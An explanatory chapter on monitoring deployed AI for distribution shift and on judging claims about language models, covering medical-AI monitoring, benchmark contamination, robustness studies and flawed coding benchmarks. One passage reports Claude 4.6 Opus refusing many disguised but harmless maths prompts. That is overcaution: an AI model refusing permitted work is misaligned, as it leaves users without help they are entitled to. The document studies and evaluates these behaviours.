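Richards and colleagues tested five training techniques that use no local labels, and the best cut the DollarStreet gap by 1.7 points. Retraining the last layer on DollarStreet data cut it by 11.7 points. The comparison is inexact because the techniques were tested on a different network and the retraining used the whole DollarStreet training set, far more than a few labels. The difference is still large, and specialised methods in DomainBed rarely beat ERM by even one point.

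A developer who can get local labels should usually collect some before trying a new training method. Methods that don't need local labels still matter when the model must work from the first day, or when nobody knows where it will be deployed next. The two approaches also work together, because a network that already has good features needs fewer local labels to adapt.

A hospital can't fairly test a model on the same labelled cases it used to retrain or choose that model, so it should keep some labelled cases aside until it has made its choice.

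### What to monitor after release

A good result at installation can become outdated. To investigate a later problem, the people who run a model need to have logged:

- the input, or a summary of it, with the time, site and equipment
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software
- the answer, its confidence and any refusal to answer
- whether staff saw the answer and what they did next
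- the eventual outcome, and how and when somebody established it.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance, including whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups. The two can easily disagree. With 100,000 patients in each of two periods, a difference of 0.2 years in average age can be statistically significant but would rarely affect a diagnosis. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on individual inputs can be too sensitive for this reason. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed, for example because a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.

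*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for a signal that changes only when accuracy falls, such as growing disagreement between models. Like any estimate made without labels, this signal can work only under some assumption about the shift. A safer way to use input alarms is to label more cases when one goes off, in line with a suggestion in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).

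Regular checks need a correction for repeated testing. If a hospital runs a new test every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The monitor tracks the running risk, which is the model's average loss since monitoring began. This average can react slowly. If the error rate is 10% for 100 weeks and then doubles, the running average is only 10.9% ten weeks later. A hospital should also look at recent weeks separately.

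### When treatment changes the labels

Outcomes recorded after release can be misleading labels, because staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose a model raises 200 alerts, and 100 of those patients would deteriorate without treatment, so half the alerts are correct. If doctors treat all 200 patients and prevent half of the deteriorations, only 50 alerts, or 25%, will look correct in the records. The model will appear less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment. Retraining it on these records would make it underestimate the danger of the warning signs.

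The bias can also make a model look better. If patients with alerts get more tests, doctors will miss fewer cases among them than among other patients, so the model will seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does. The sepsis alerts could have had a similar effect by prompting the treatment that counted towards the diagnosis.

Before launch, hospitals can test the model by recording its answers without showing them to staff. After launch, specialists who can't see the model's answers can review a random sample of patients, including some without alerts. This review reduces the bias from unequal testing, but it can't show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Estimating that requires a comparison group, such as patients in a randomised trial whose doctors don't see the alerts.

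### When to stop or retrain

The hospital should decide before launch what accuracy it requires and who has the authority to switch the model off. At 80% accuracy, labelling 50 random cases a month gives an interval of about ±11 percentage points for each month and ±5.5 points over four months. Serious harm or a sudden collapse in accuracy would justify switching the model off without waiting for the interval to narrow.

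The right repair depends on the cause. If a software update has changed the units of a blood test, the hospital should fix the data feed, because retraining would fit the model to the fault. If the disease has become rarer but looks the same, a new alert threshold may be enough. A new scanner may call for retraining the last layer, while a new definition of the disease requires new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that population changes and data faults can occur together, so finding one cause doesn't rule out another. Before replacing the old model with a retrained one, the hospital should test both on the same fresh labelled cases.

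The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices' performance after sale. Medical regulators also restrict what a manufacturer may change. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Retraining outside the plan may need fresh approval, so a manufacturer that expects to retrain for new scanners or hospitals should include this in the plan.

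## Judging claims about language models and agents

A general language model is often harder to judge than a hospital's X-ray model, whose purpose is known to the hospital and whose training data is known to the manufacturer. The developer of a language model may keep the training data secret, and users may ask for anything from a recipe to a mathematical proof. Some language models also work as agents, which use tools and carry out a task over many steps, so scores on single questions are weak evidence of how well they do the whole task.

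### Why unfamiliar data are hard to define

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, adapt the definition of out-of-distribution data to such models. Developers train them in stages, typically on a huge body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, then on people's preferences between responses. Each stage k has its own distribution p_k, and an input x is out-of-distribution for that stage if

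p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a chosen threshold. The same input can be familiar at one stage and unfamiliar at another. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of the original text but none of the instruction examples. The model may then have the knowledge it needs and still fail to do what the user asked.

Outsiders can't calculate p_k without the data. Even a developer would find the definition awkward to apply, because almost any long text has a tiny probability, whether or not its kind is familiar. A chatbot's developer also can't list everything that users will ask, whereas a camera-trap developer can list what may change at a new site.

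Testers therefore try to answer narrower questions. They write new test items, alter old ones, ask about events after training, or give the model real work. New items, for example, rule out sample contamination but not domain contamination, because the training data may contain thousands of items of the same kind.

### Fresh questions in school mathematics

The best-known early tests of this sort used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only basic arithmetic. By June 2024 the top models were getting more than 95% of the test questions right, but the questions had been public for three years.

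In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the rebuilt ImageNet test and commissioned a new test set, GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any on which the two answers differed. After further checks and matching the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, they kept 1,205 problems.

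The two sets were very similar in difficulty. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

The worst models lost up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference in scores between two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of two points but is unlikely to explain one of eight. Models in the Phi and Mistral families nearly always did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

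A model can memorise some of a test and still generalise. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on new problems than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score was too high. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters, so most of its ability was real.

### Altered questions and a disputed conclusion

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed existing questions instead of writing new ones. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the 5,000 questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the variants. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did.

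Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on maths problems with an added clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They hypothesised that language models could not reason logically and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

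The first part of this evidence has since become weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in difficulty between the templates:

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β·V + u_t

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, and u_t is the difficulty of template t. The effect of altering the question, β, was statistically significant for only eight models. That is still many more than the one in 20 we would expect by chance, so some models did react to the changes. But Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Controlling for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the cases that were still significant. For five of the eight models, the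 effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, such as asking for a short Python program.

The larger numbers may explain why so many models did worse on the variants. All 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those were slightly easier than the variants, every model's original score would be a little too high. The new analysis doesn't rule out a small drop in the other 12 models, because 100 questions are too few to detect one reliably. It also didn't cover the tests that added irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops.

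### How newer models handle altered questions

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, at increasing levels of severity. The table gives four models' accuracy in per cent. In every row except the first, versions whose text changed more carry more weight.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
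|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Unneeded background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, which are no longer current, handled everything except conflicting instructions. Some of those errors may not be failures, since some versions included an explicit instruction to disregard the problem. The irrelevant sentences may also have been easier to ignore than the clause about small kiwis, which was designed to prompt a subtraction.

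Golsefid also made some questions impossible to answer. All four models flagged missing essential information in 92–95% of cases. When a question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary arithmetic, flagged it 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have made models more likely to give one, but they still flagged missing information under the same prompt. Another model graded these responses, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones.

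*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Each problem was disguised in 13 ways, for instance by spelling every word backwards, writing the text in a zigzag, or alternating its words with those of another problem. The prompts included instructions for undoing each disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised prompts, but those refusals are little evidence of how well it does mathematics. Open models did much worse, with an average drop in accuracy of up to 54%. Some of that drop may come from the limit on response length, because responses that reached the limit were marked wrong.

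In their second experiment, which matters more for agents, they put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, was less accurate on the last problem after working through the earlier ones. A developer who has tested such a model on single problems should expect it to make more mistakes late in a long session.

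Neither Golsefid's answerable questions nor Golikov and colleagues' disguised ones rule out memorisation, because the correct answer stays the same and a model that recognises the original problem can recall it. GSM-Symbolic changed the numbers, so a remembered answer would not help.

### Whether robustness comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust to rewording once they have mastered a task. They ran nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, with different wording, examples or random settings, or with stray characters added. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

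Average accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model was right 95–97% of the time, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81–94% of the questions. High accuracy alone would not produce this much consistency. A model that was right 96% of the time, with errors falling at random across the versions, would get all 24 right for only about 38% (0.96²⁴) of the questions.

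Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers can put less effort into measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks. Their experiment only partly supports these conclusions. As with accuracy on the line, a line fitted across tasks of very different difficulty can fit well overall but still be a poor guide for choosing between two models. On one reading task, two models from the same family differed by one point in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times also counts as robust. The study tested no closed models, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they made only light changes to the prompt and did not cover stronger attacks or tool use.

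Wang and colleagues argue that foundation models face kinds of shift that older research did not deal with. A user may ask about yesterday's news, the product of two twenty-digit numbers, or the use of a new drug in an unusual group of patients. In their view, adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact that is absent from both the training data and the data available during use, so the model has to look it up, use a tool, or pass the question to a person. They want systems that work out what is unfamiliar about an input, choose a response and check the result.

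The argument about missing facts is sound, but it doesn't show that such systems work well in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main formal result is true by design, since a model with extra resources can always do at least what it could do without them. They offer no new experiments, and they concede that retrieval and tools introduce their own errors. Some of the shifts are also less new than they suggest. For example, an election that changes the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" is a case of concept shift. The new difficulties are that outsiders can't see the training data and nobody can list the tasks.

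The two papers are compatible because they are about different changes. When a question is only reworded, the right answer and the knowledge it requires stay the same, and the evidence favours Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, at least for strong models. But a model can have mastered questions about politics and still give the same outdated answer to all 24 wordings of a question. Golsefid's results also show a limit to mastery, since the model that solved 98% of the ordinary problems almost never objected to an impossible one.

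### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, was for a long time the standard test for programming. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model hasn't seen, which check that the fault is fixed and that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had checked each task.

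OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. One is that many of its tests reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

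About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If models could pass none of them legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left room for only about three more points of measurable progress.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fix or description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave an exact fix after seeing only a short piece of the description. It had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and linked that setting to a later version of the software.

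This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI's statement that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement is therefore stronger than its evidence. There is still a good case for dropping the benchmark, because faulty tests lowered scores and remembered fixes raised them, both by unknown amounts.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the test. It reports that scores rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on text length in February 2026, so comparing one model's score from before the upgrade with another's from after it would be unfair. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes the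 later history of each project so that an agent can't look up the human fix during the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. That would leave about 512 sound tasks, so a model that passed 80.3%, or 587, would have passed at least 75 broken ones, either because the tests accepted an incomplete fix or because the model met requirements that the prompt didn't state.

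### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even sound tests can pass code that isn't good enough to accept. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that had already been accepted into the projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

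Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after this adjustment. The adjusted score was on average 24 points below the test score. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the fault. METR notes that the agents had one attempt, while a human developer would revise the work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models, although scores based on tests alone could still be too high for them.

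Newer benchmarks try to measure acceptance directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented one from the coding company Cognition in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version's grading. An agent gets a real project and one hard problem to solve alone. Graders run hidden tests on its change, then apply criteria written by the project's maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, leaves the rest of the program working, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

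Written criteria make grading more consistent than asking maintainers each time, though they can cover only the objections that somebody thought of beforehand.

### Questions whose answers did not exist

Forecasting questions test a model on answers it cannot have memorised, provided that it answers before the event. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, so testers can compare the two directly.

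A bot that does well in a forecasting tournament can apply what it has learned to new events. Those events may still be familiar kinds, such as elections or price changes, and forecasting sites choose questions that will have a clear answer within months. A good record on these questions doesn't show how a model would handle a vague question about the next decade.

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test. A proof of one can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found it. Testers should list the problems beforehand and count how many are solved, because a collection of successes leaves out the problems that remain unsolved.

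If a model solves an open problem, it is hard to argue that it only imitates solution steps from its training data, which is what Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised about language models in 2024. Its proof may use known methods, as human mathematicians' proofs do, but combining known methods to settle a new question is generalisation.

Success on open mathematical problems doesn't automatically transfer to work that is harder to check than a proof. If a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 95% of the time, and mathematicians or software can reliably identify it by checking each attempt. A user who asks the same system for a business plan has no such check and may get any of the attempts, including a bad one.

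### Paid work and open-ended tasks

The Remote Labor Index is one of the best tests of open-ended work. It gives agents real projects that paid freelancers had completed, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Those agents are now old, so the figure is a baseline for later comparisons and doesn't show what current agents can do.

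A score on freelance projects is hard to compare with a score on tasks that have checkable answers, because a percentage on one benchmark has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. An easier selection of projects would raise the score without any change in the agents.

Whether an agent saves money depends partly on how quickly the client can spot a bad result, which the score doesn't measure. A company could test this by having an agent redo some of the company's finished projects, mixing the results with the originals, and asking staff to judge them without knowing which is which.

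### When people use the model

Most tests of language models leave out the user. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people received descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

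Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

Both tests used the same medical facts, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the difference. Bean and colleagues attribute it to the interaction between people and chatbots. A person may leave out a symptom that the written description includes, which shifts the model's input. They may also fail to pick the right suggestion from a reply, even when the reply is good. As in the Thai eye clinics, accuracy on complete, well-prepared cases poorly predicted the results once ordinary people were involved.

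Tests that replaced the participants with simulated patients did not predict the results with real people. The participants were acting out scenarios rather than seeking help for themselves, and all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms the user has left out or at making the most urgent advice stand out. A developer would need to repeat the trial with ordinary users and a control group to show this.
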